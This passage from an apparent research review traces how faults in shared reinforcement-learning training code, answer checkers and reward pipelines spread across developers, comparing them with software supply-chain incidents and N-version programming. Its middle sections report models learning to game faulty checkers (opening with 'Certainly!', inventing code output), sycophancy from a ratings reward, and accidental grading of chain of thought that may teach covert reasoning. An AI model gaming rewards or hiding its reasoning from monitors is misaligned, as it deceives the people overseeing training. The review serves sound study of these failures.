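A simple example is GRPO's length bias, which weakens the correction for long wrong answers. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones, which get a larger boost per token.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) described this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they listed: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's published objective contains no such division. The mistake was in PPO code before the GRPO paper appeared, so that paper cannot be its only source. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining software, the same origin that Limozin and colleagues gave for the loss-averaging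 bug.

To test the effect of the bias, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of by response length. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but once it began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five mathematics tests, the corrected model's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy held up, so most of the difference would not have shown up in accuracy scores. The experiment does not show how much of the change came from the length correction alone, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the spread of the rewards.

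The bias may also have misled researchers about what training achieves. DeepSeek had reported that R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its own work. Other teams, including those behind SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, reproduced the growth. Their results were weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams usually is, because the code of both projects had a bias that can lengthen responses without improving them. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, also doubt that longer responses show better reasoning. They attribute the growth mainly to giving every token an equal share of the credit and then scaling by length.

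Some later studies found that correcting the bias made little difference to their results. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared what models learn from right and wrong answers, and reports that its findings hold despite the bias. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied faulty rewards and found similar results with Dr. GRPO and two other variants of GRPO. Neither study focused mainly on response length, so they suggest only that the bias leaves many conclusions about other topics intact.

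Egashira and colleagues note that TRL now defaults to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that avoids the bias by giving every token in a batch equal weight. Users who select the original GRPO loss, perhaps to reproduce an older paper, reintroduce the bias.

### Right answers marked wrong

For mathematics problems, the reward usually comes from a checker (often called a "verifier"), a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a known one. The comparison relies on hand-written rules about which expressions are equal, and no set of rules covers every case, so a checker may fail to recognise that 3 hours is the same as 180 minutes, or that an angle of 0.5π is 90°.

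Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely reused checkers: the one supplied with verl, one from the Qwen-Math project, and Hugging Face's Math-Verify. They took problems from four popular training sets and had GPT-4o judge which responses were right, after confirming on 1,000 examples that it nearly always agreed with people. More than 99 per cent of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 14 per cent of right answers on average, and up to 22 per cent on the hardest set. On a set of general science questions, Math-Verify recognised only 47 per cent of right answers. The checkers rejected right answers more often as models improved, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

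Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined another checker, Prime Verifier, which many verl users rely on. They generated four responses to each of about 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier marked 226,000 responses wrong, but 87,000 of those were right, which is 38.5 per cent of the rejected responses and about 9 per cent of all responses. Xu and colleagues counted a rejection as mistaken only if two language models both judged the answer right, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one error. Most of the mistaken rejections involved ordinary words in an answer, formatting or notation.

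During training, Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20 per cent of rollouts. Early on, it accepted no answers for half of the prompts, when only about 35 per cent had no correct answer. Such prompts contribute nothing in GRPO, so the model could not learn from some of the hardest problems.

A mistaken rejection can also train the model away from correct answers. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, but the checker rejects one of them because of its notation. That rollout's advantage drops from +0.87 to −0.5, so training makes it less likely, even though its answer is correct.

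Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared two ways of checking its answers. With Math-Verify alone, the model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0 to 55.0. It rose to 57.3 when a small language model rechecked every answer that Math-Verify rejected. Longer training did not close the gap. The loss from using Math-Verify alone is modest, but any team that trains on similar data with the same checker would probably see some of it.

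### How GRPO magnifies a checker's mistakes

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that this gives extra weight to questions that almost all or almost none of the rollouts get right. In a group of eight, for example, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is about 1.5 times as large when one rollout is right as when four are.

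This matters more when the checker makes mistakes. If all eight rollouts are right, the question should contribute nothing to training. If the checker wrongly rejects one of them, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.47, the lowest possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1. Everything the model learns from the question then comes from the checker's mistake.

Such one-sided groups are common. Mu and colleagues drew eight rollouts for each problem in two popular datasets, and all eight got the same mark on 53 per cent of the problems in one and 73 per cent in the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, warns that GRPO also amplifies wrong answers that a checker accepts.

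### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A faulty line of code makes the same mistake on every response of the same kind, so a model can learn to trigger the mistake or avoid it. Earlier research often found checker errors fairly harmless, but at least one such finding concerned random errors. Egashira and colleagues cite a group that reported little loss from training with up to 40 per cent of the marks reversed at random.

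Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used TRL to train two models, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. With the perfect checker, both improved from about 20 to 90 per cent correct.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on accuracy | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
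| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower progress, similar final result | Drop the mark |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower progress | Answer in Chinese (Qwen) or add repetitive English words that fooled the language detector (OLMo) |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level | Give approximate answers |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level | Open with "Certainly!" |
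| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls almost to zero | Write Python code and make up its output |

The model that switched to Chinese shows why test scores alone are not enough. Its accuracy kept improving, so training would have looked slow but successful to anyone who checked only the scores, although a user who asked a question in English would have noticed the fault at once.

A checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict how much it would harm the model. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but produced a worse model, probably because it rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates. For the word-based errors, the outcome depended on the behaviour that came with the word. A model can say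 "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, but a model that invents a program's output skips the calculation.

Using a perfect checker for one training step in ten largely rescued the runs that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the odd behaviour survived in most cases because the model learned to combine it with correct answers. Occasional use of a second, independent checker might therefore restore a model's scores without removing behaviour learned from the faulty checker.

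These experiments used deliberate errors on a single arithmetic task. The popular mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, the milder kind of mistake in these experiments. Such rejections may still do lasting harm if a checker rejects nearly every answer to some type of question, because the model then cannot learn to answer that type. This could explain why the gap that Huang and colleagues measured did not close.

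A checker is more likely to accept wrong answers when it is a language model or a set of software tests. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to judge answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses. When they used this judge in training, the policy learned to write patterns that the judge wrongly accepted, and the reward rose above what GPT-4o's judgements supported. They also found that blank characters or garbled text easily fooled language models that reason before giving a verdict. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) inserted realistic bugs into checkers for mathematics, tool use and code. Simple search methods reliably found wrong responses that earned high rewards.

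### When a broken reward looks healthy

A badly broken reward does not always ruin training, so a developer may not notice it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) shows that random rewards can improve the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B if its training prompts cover only a narrow range of mathematics. Clay and colleagues explain that the model already produces the right answer often, so random rewards reinforce it more often than any other answer. With a broad mix of prompts, random rewards made models worse. A team that trains a Qwen model on mathematics alone could therefore see its scores rise while its reward code returned meaningless numbers.

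A faulty checker can also lead researchers to false conclusions. Some had claimed that reinforcement learning still worked when every answer in the training data was wrong. According to *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Zhu and Kang traced this result to a checker that had rejected right answers, so those answers ended up in the supposedly wrong data. Egashira and colleagues report that when Zhu and Kang used random answers instead, performance collapsed completely.

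### Reward faults inside single companies

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a reward bug that changed a model's behaviour. OpenAI was training GPT-2 to continue text in a positive tone, with human labellers judging the results. When its researchers reorganised their code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the labellers disliked. OpenAI had told the labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

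OpenAI explains that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. OpenAI does not show the code, but one plausible explanation is that the reward already included the penalty, in the form r − β·KL. Reversing this whole expression would give −r + β·KL, which rewards the model for drifting away from ordinary language. Reversing the KL term again would give −r − β·KL, which favours the worst content while keeping the language fluent.

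A reward can also change behaviour when the code works as intended. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. Lambert explains in his lectures that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it outweighed the main rewards. Offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the new model. Expert testers thought something felt "off", but OpenAI did not test for flattery before release. Frameworks that combine several rewards need default weights, so a similar misjudgement could spread through a default even without a bug.

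In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed another kind of fault, in which the code that assigns rewards received the model's chain of thought (CoT) by mistake. The CoT is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read it for signs of cheating or hidden aims. They try not to reward or penalise it, because doing so could teach a model to write reassuring reasoning without changing what it does.

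Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an error that gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. It occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Anthropic had trained two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, with the same error in place.

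Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason covertly or keep secrets. In one test, Mythos Preview completed a hidden side task undetected in about 3.8 per cent of the transcripts with long reasoning, compared with almost none for earlier models. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the increase is weak evidence of the error's effect.

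*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists two earlier incidents of this kind. A separate technical error exposed reasoning in a smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training, and a miscommunication led to exposure in Claude Opus 4. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier technical error. A fault in one company's software can evidently affect several models before anyone notices.

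In a similar case at OpenAI, language models that graded responses during training could also see the reasoning behind them, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI discovered this by building an automated scan and running it on past training runs. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The fault also affected other models, including GPT-5.4 Instant.

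OpenAI found no clear effect on the grader's scores, and OpenAI's measure of how well a model's reasoning reveals its behaviour stayed roughly constant. OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that measure unaffected, but did not rerun it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis but identified a gap in it. If the model mentioned a worrying goal in one of every 1,000 affected episodes, and the grader marked down only those, training might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the general measure. The effect on the grader would be too small to detect but could still matter in a very large training run. Redwood estimated about a 3 per cent chance that the fault had suppressed worrying statements of this kind.

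### The missing evidence across developers

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic arose in private software, which makes them harder to connect to monoculture risk than faults in public code would be. The GPT-2 and GPT-4o cases show that a badly handled reward can change what a model does. The cases of exposed reasoning show that one fault can reach several of a developer's models, although neither company measured a clear change in behaviour in those cases. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the faulty code, and they may have made the same easy mistake separately.

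Several public software projects shared the length bias, and many teams reuse the same checkers, but researchers measured the effects only on models they had trained themselves. Nobody has shown that a reward fault in a shared framework changed the behaviour of models from several developers.

To show that a shared fault in reward code had caused the same behaviour in different developers' models, an investigator would need a known fault in a framework and records of at least two developers training with the faulty version. They would then test the resulting models for behaviour the fault should cause, such as guessing, needlessly long wrong answers or an unexpected change of language. Finding the same behaviour in every model would not be enough, because the developers may also have used similar data. The investigator would have to repeat the training with only the fault corrected, using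 several random seeds, and see whether the behaviour went away.

*Checking the Checkers* finds that studies rarely describe a checker in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors. It recommends measuring those errors on the model's own responses throughout training, because a checker that works well on early responses may fail on those the model learns to write later.

The length bias is a practical place to start. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero come from different teams, but their public code contains the same faulty division. Researchers could repeat each project's training with only that division corrected, then compare the length of the wrong answers. If the wrong answers became much shorter in both projects, this would be direct evidence that a common fault had changed the behaviour of models from separate developers, although these are research models that few people use.

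## What supply-chain incidents show about how faults and fixes travel

Security researchers have traced faults through several companies' software, and their records often show when a fault arrived, who noticed it and how long each project took to fix it. Nobody has traced a training fault through several companies' models. The security incidents involve break-ins and crashes, so they are good evidence of how code spreads but don't directly show how a faulty line of code changes a model.

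### A flaw copied between inference engines

The closest case is ShadowMQ, a flaw described in November 2025 by Oligo Security, which sells tools that protect software while it runs. It affected several generating engines, more commonly called inference engines, including vLLM and SGLang, the usual choices in post-training. The engines read network messages in a way that could let the sender take control of the server.

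Oligo found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack. After Meta repaired it, Oligo's researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere. SGLang's faulty file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular had borrowed code for its Max Server from both vLLM and SGLang, so some of that code may have been copied from vLLM into SGLang and then into Max Server.

| Project | Maintainer | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
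| Llama Stack | Meta | Safer message format | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Open-source project | New engine became the default | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Check on who sent each message | May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Safer message format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete | Still open in November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft | None | Still open in November 2025 |

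Meta's repair did not remove the flaw from the other five projects. Each team had to learn of the problem and write its own correction, and the next repairs came seven months later. vLLM's repair was only partial. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, it changed the default engine but left the flaw in the old one, so anyone who switched back would have been vulnerable again.

Copying may not explain every case. Oligo traces where the code in SGLang and Max Server came from, but for the other projects it reports only that the code is nearly identical. Some programmers may have made the mistake separately, since all the projects used the same messaging library and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warns about the risky function. AI coding tools also tend to repeat common examples, whether or not they are safe, and code obtained that way has no "Adapted from" line to show its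 origin.

Someone looked for ShadowMQ in one project after another, but nobody did the same for the averaging error in supervised fine-tuning until Limozin and colleagues did, 18 months after Unsloth's correction.

### How often copies miss a fix

Even an active fork takes only some of the original project's fixes. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (2024) examined Neovim, a text editor that began as a fork of Vim. Neovim's developers had ported about 46 per cent of Vim's patches and more than 76 per cent of its security patches. Half of those security patches took over 37 days to arrive, and more than a quarter took over three months.

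Some of Vim's patches were irrelevant to Neovim, so the lower figure doesn't mean its developers missed half of what they needed. But the security label probably helped, because it shows fork maintainers which changes they can't skip. Corrections to training code seldom have such a label, and maintainers have little reason to hurry when a release note is as vague as the one for Limozin's DeepSpeed correction.

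Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, searched a vast archive of public code for known security flaws. They started from 7,162 projects with recorded flaws and found 2.2 million forks that had contained one of these flaws at some point. The latest version of 1.7 million of these forks still appeared to lack the fix. Most were probably personal copies that nobody else used, since only 1,364 had more than 100 stars and 10 forks of their own.

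The automatic search also missed fixes that developers had written in a different form. One of the researchers checked 195 suspected cases in popular forks by hand and found that 135 lacked a fix. Two forks accounted for more than half of the 195. The team then wrote to the maintainers and received 13 replies, nine of which confirmed the flaw. The maintainers of Sony's fork of Linux fixed theirs within days, but most of those who replied said they lacked the people to keep up.

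Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 3,820 actively developed forks. Changes that reached the whole family of forks took a median of about three days from writing to adoption by the last fork, but one in ten took more than 50 days. Waiting for forks to pull in the change accounted for 73 per cent of the time, far more than review by the original project's maintainers. These figures exclude changes that never arrived, and the researchers could not detect changes that developers had copied by hand.

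Zhu and colleagues found 414 forks whose owners had pulled in upstream changes more than 1,000 times, yet the average delay was still over 10 days. In the other direction, the median fork offered only 7 per cent of its own changes to the original project, although maintainers accepted 90 per cent of the proposals they received from forks. Many of the changes not offered were customisations that nobody else would want, but if a company corrects a loss calculation in its own fork of verl, verl's other users may well never hear of it.

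Fixes are harder to carry over to pasted files than to forks, because there is often no record of where the files came from. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 cases of copying. Only 4.3 per cent recorded a traceable source, and only 2 per cent recorded the version. The paper also identified 17,314 code changes that had copied files with known security flaws. The exact official fix later appeared in 47 per cent of these, and the faulty file was changed in some way in up to 84 per cent, though some of those edits may have been unrelated to the flaw. The median delay between the original fix and the change to the copy was 640 days in cases where it could be measured.

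The search could detect only exact copies. It would have missed a file that someone had adapted, like the one in SGLang, and programmers who borrow training code usually have to adapt it. The studies could also search for security flaws because those flaws had public records. No comparable list of training faults exists, so the owners of copied training code probably miss more corrections than these figures suggest.

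### Faults and fixes in shared packages

Automatic distribution removes these delays for both faults and fixes. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a routine update that crashed the computers that received it. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices had been affected, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was severe because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines and other businesses that run critical services. The number of users can therefore be a poor guide to the harm a shared fault will do.

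CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the program. One was written to use 21 inputs, but the other supplied only 20. The mismatch had been there since February, but it caused no trouble at first because the tests and earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July update required a particular value, so the program had to read the missing input. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the update because it was also written for 21 inputs. The DeepSpeed fault was similarly dormant until a user combined three settings.

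Customers could keep CrowdStrike's main program one or two versions behind the latest. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), this choice did not cover the type of update that failed. The company has since given customers more control over these updates and now releases them in stages, starting with a small group.

Updates to training frameworks usually spread more slowly than CrowdStrike's did, because each team decides when to upgrade. Hosted training services are more like CrowdStrike, because the provider controls when customers get an update, and they too could release changes in stages. Staged releases would stop a fault that crashes runs, but not a silent one unless the provider trained the same model with the old and new versions and compared the results.

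A package can also spread quickly without automatic updates, as an attack on LiteLLM showed in 2026. LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. It doesn't train models, but it is distributed through PyPI, the same index as TRL. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two versions that stole passwords and access keys. According to a Python security advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026), they had obtained the means to publish through an earlier attack on Trivy, which LiteLLM's developers were using to scan their software for security problems.

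Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, whereas NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says PyPI blocked them at 13:38, three hours after the upload. How widely they spread is even less certain. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, from Shi's AI Notebook, reports 46,996 downloads but is a weak source. The security firm Endor Labs put LiteLLM's normal traffic at more than 95 million downloads a month, according to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*. At that rate there would be roughly 98,000 downloads in 46 minutes, so 47,000 downloads of the bad versions is plausible if about half of the traffic went to older ones. Fewer people would have been affected, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

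Pinning, or fixing the exact version of a package that a project installs, made a large difference. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made installation) were safe because it pinned its packages. Those who asked for the latest version were exposed, as were some who never chose LiteLLM but used another package that installed it.

Pinning delays fixes as much as it delays faults. A fix for a different bug introduced the DeepSpeed fault in September 2024. A team that had pinned DeepSpeed a month earlier would have avoided the new fault but kept the old bug, while a team that pinned it in 2025 would still have the new fault today. Waiting a week before each upgrade is a common compromise, and it would have avoided the LiteLLM attack. However, it works only if somebody else finds the problem during that week, which is unlikely with a silent fault.

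Sharing can also make a fault easier to deal with. PyPI could block the bad LiteLLM versions for everyone at once, CrowdStrike could withdraw its update centrally, and DeepSpeed's correction needed only one new release. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about large families of forks, where one fix that spreads well can reach hundreds of projects. Nobody could fix ShadowMQ in one place, and it still affected two of the six projects 13 months after the first repair.

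Each layer of copying between a fix and its users adds delay. The mapping library GDAL contains a copy of the image library LibTIFF. GDAL's developers copied a LibTIFF security fix within three days, but needed at least 61 days to get it to the 20,768 projects that depend on GDAL (He et al.).

### Who maintains the shared code

A central project can repair its users' software quickly only if it has people to do the work. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. It put passwords, encryption keys and other private data at risk on up to half of popular secure websites, according to Durumeric's *The Matter of Heartbleed*. OpenSSL had one full-time employee. ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* reported at the time that the president of OpenSSL's foundation wanted about six. The president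 told LinuxInsider that the foundation typically received less than $2,000 a year in donations.

Millions of people relied on OpenSSL, but that did not increase the number who checked it. TRL's download count is equally poor evidence that anyone has examined its loss calculation. The comparison with OpenSSL fits better for the smaller packages that the best-known frameworks depend on, because companies such as Hugging Face and ByteDance pay people to work on the frameworks themselves. Lack of money does not always explain why faults persist, though, since the DeepSpeed fault remained after someone pointed it out in a comment.

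Attackers can also exploit thin staffing. xz is a widely used compression library that one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained for years. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin harmless improvements in October 2021. The following spring, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022, and in February 2024 published a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux systems without logging in.

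A developer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor about five weeks later because remote logins had become slow, taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 in one test. Freund (2024) noted in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that Linux distributions had adopted the bad versions mostly in pre-release editions. The distributions' slowness to adopt new software protected most users.

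The DeepSpeed, averaging and KL faults all appear to have been accidents. Someone with Tan's level of access to a training framework could cause similar faults on purpose, and reviewers would have trouble telling them from honest mistakes. A wrong coefficient wouldn't necessarily slow anything down, so there might be no warning sign like the slow logins. But the attacker would have little control over which models changed or how, and would benefit much sooner from stealing passwords, as the LiteLLM attackers did.

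Defences against attackers do little to prevent accidental faults. LiteLLM's developers now sign their Docker images so that users can check where the images came from, but a signature would not have stopped the DeepSpeed fault, which a genuine contributor introduced through the normal process.

### Why training faults are harder to undo

The table compares the DeepSpeed fault with four of these incidents.

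| Fault | Time in circulation | What exposed it | Work left after the software fix | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | Crashes | Delete a file on each crashed computer | Accident |
| LiteLLM | 40 minutes to 3 hours | Crashes | Replace passwords and keys | Theft |
| xz | About 5 weeks | Slow logins | Rebuild machines that may have run it | Planned backdoor |
| ShadowMQ | At least 13 months | A search of the code | Repair the remaining copies | Accident |
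| DeepSpeed | About 18 months | An investigation of weak test results | Retrain affected models | Accident |

People noticed the two fastest-spreading faults first because both crashed computers. In LiteLLM's case this was luck. According to the security company Trend Micro, a bug in the attackers' program overloaded the machines it ran on. A training fault that causes no obvious errors can spread far more slowly and still reach many models, because it can go unnoticed for longer.

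Updating the software is often enough to make a server safe if nobody has already exploited the flaw. Heartbleed was harder to fix because attackers might have copied the secret keys that websites use to prove their identity. Site owners therefore had to update OpenSSL and also replace their certificates, the digital documents tied to those keys. Dumitraș (2014) reports that owners of popular sites updated most of their servers quickly, but that over 73 per cent of the vulnerable certificates had not been reissued three weeks after the disclosure.

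CrowdStrike withdrew its update, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed. According to GeekWire, the repair involved starting each machine in safe mode and deleting the faulty file. It took until 29 July, ten days after the crash, for about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's installations to be back online.

A model trained with faulty code has a similar problem, but the remedy costs much more than a new certificate. Updating DeepSpeed corrects future runs but doesn't change finished models. To fix those, the developer has to repeat the training, or at least train the model further and test whether the effect has gone. People who have downloaded the model may keep using the old weights even after the developer corrects it. Others may fine-tune it or train new models on its responses, which could pass on the effect without any of the code.

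Developers also need to know which models to retrain. LiteLLM's developers published scripts that search a company's build records for the two bad version numbers. A model developer could search for old versions of DeepSpeed in the same way, but would also need to know whether each run had combined ZeRO stage 1 or 2 with an offloaded optimiser and gradient accumulation, possibly for models trained more than a year earlier.

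## Whether separate implementations fail independently

Retraining is expensive, so finding a fault early is worth considerable effort. A second framework can help, as it did when a comparison with verl exposed the DeepSpeed fault. But the same comparison would not have exposed the averaging fault while verl shared it. The value of separate implementations therefore depends on how often people who write the same program independently make the same mistake.

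### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have worked on this question since the 1970s, when researchers proposed N-version programming for critical systems. In this method, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

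In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately but from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

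Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle could be either 0° or 180°. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the students' mathematics, not on the specification. Training code often has similar faults, where plausible mathematics is wrong in one detail.

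Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former UCLA students disputed the result. They objected that Knight and Leveson had imposed no development method, that 200 tests were too few for safety-critical software, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. Their own experiment at UCLA had used stricter rules and produced very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without measuring how often programs failed together, and that quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA group that included one of the critics later tested programs written under rules much like UCLA's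 and also found that failures were not independent.

Extra versions reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Three versions voting together failed on 0.004 per cent of inputs on average, about a seventeenth of the rate for one version. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the far larger gain that independent failures would have given.

The interceptor task may also have made programs unusually likely to fail together. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) notes that the task combines many conditions with "or", so a wrong value for one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. Unrelated errors in two programs therefore tend to show up on the same inputs. Later experiments had less of this masking, but their results still varied. In NASA's experiment, a group of three versions failed only four times less often than a single version, compared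 with about 13 times less often in a flight-control experiment with more thorough testing.

Bishop found that the specification was a leading source of shared faults. In one project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection system for a nuclear reactor, and every fault in the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in their shared specification. K3 spread from a published formula in a similar way, since separate teams correctly implemented the same flawed instructions.

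### Why hard cases matter more than average quality

A theory published shortly before the experiment explains why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a task. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x, which measures how difficult the input is. If two teams work separately, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

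P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var(θ(x))

The first term on the right is the square of the average failure rate, the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and two versions each fail on a random half of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each version's failure rate is 0.5 per cent, so if their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.0025 per cent of them. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25 per cent of the total, which is 100 times as many.

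In the same example, comparing the two versions' outputs would detect a fault on the 0.5 per cent of inputs where exactly one version fails. If versions that fail together give the same wrong answer, the comparison would miss the 0.25 per cent where both fail, which is a third of all inputs on which at least one version fails. It would miss about one in 400 such inputs if failures were independent, and 82 per cent of them if 90 per cent of programmers got the hard inputs wrong.

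Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs matter. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, and almost 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

In training software, the "inputs" are combinations of settings, models and data, and some are harder to handle than others, such as adding up a loss over responses of different lengths. Liu and colleagues found the length bias in all five of the open-source PPO implementations they listed, so comparing any two would not have revealed it. By contrast, the DeepSpeed fault was an oversight in one program's memory management, and another team had no particular reason to repeat it.

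Teams can make shared failures less likely by using different development methods. Bishop cites Littlewood and Miller's later refinement of the theory, in which each method has its own hard cases. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for another, failures can coincide even less often than they would if they were independent. A check on training code would therefore be more useful if it were written from the mathematical objective than from the same paper's pseudocode.

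### A fault in a shared design

Frameworks can also share a design without sharing the code that implements it. The training-inference mismatch, for example, affects any framework that generates rollouts with one engine and trains with another. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded the same weights into vLLM for generation and FSDP for training, and found that for some tokens one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

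Such differences arise even if neither engine contains a mistake, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they are added. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it added from left to right, since it would round back to 100 after each step. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. The engines use different routines for the same operation, and even the same routine may change its order of addition when the batch size changes.

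The standard update rule assumes that the policy being trained generated the rollouts. When separate engines handle generation and training, the rollouts come from a slightly different policy, and the software adjusts probabilities that the generating engine never used.

It was hard to tell how much damage this did, because training can collapse for many other reasons. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect with VeXact, a generation engine whose probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. The study trained models on mathematics once with vLLM and once with VeXact, keeping everything else the same. The rewards below run from 0 to 1.

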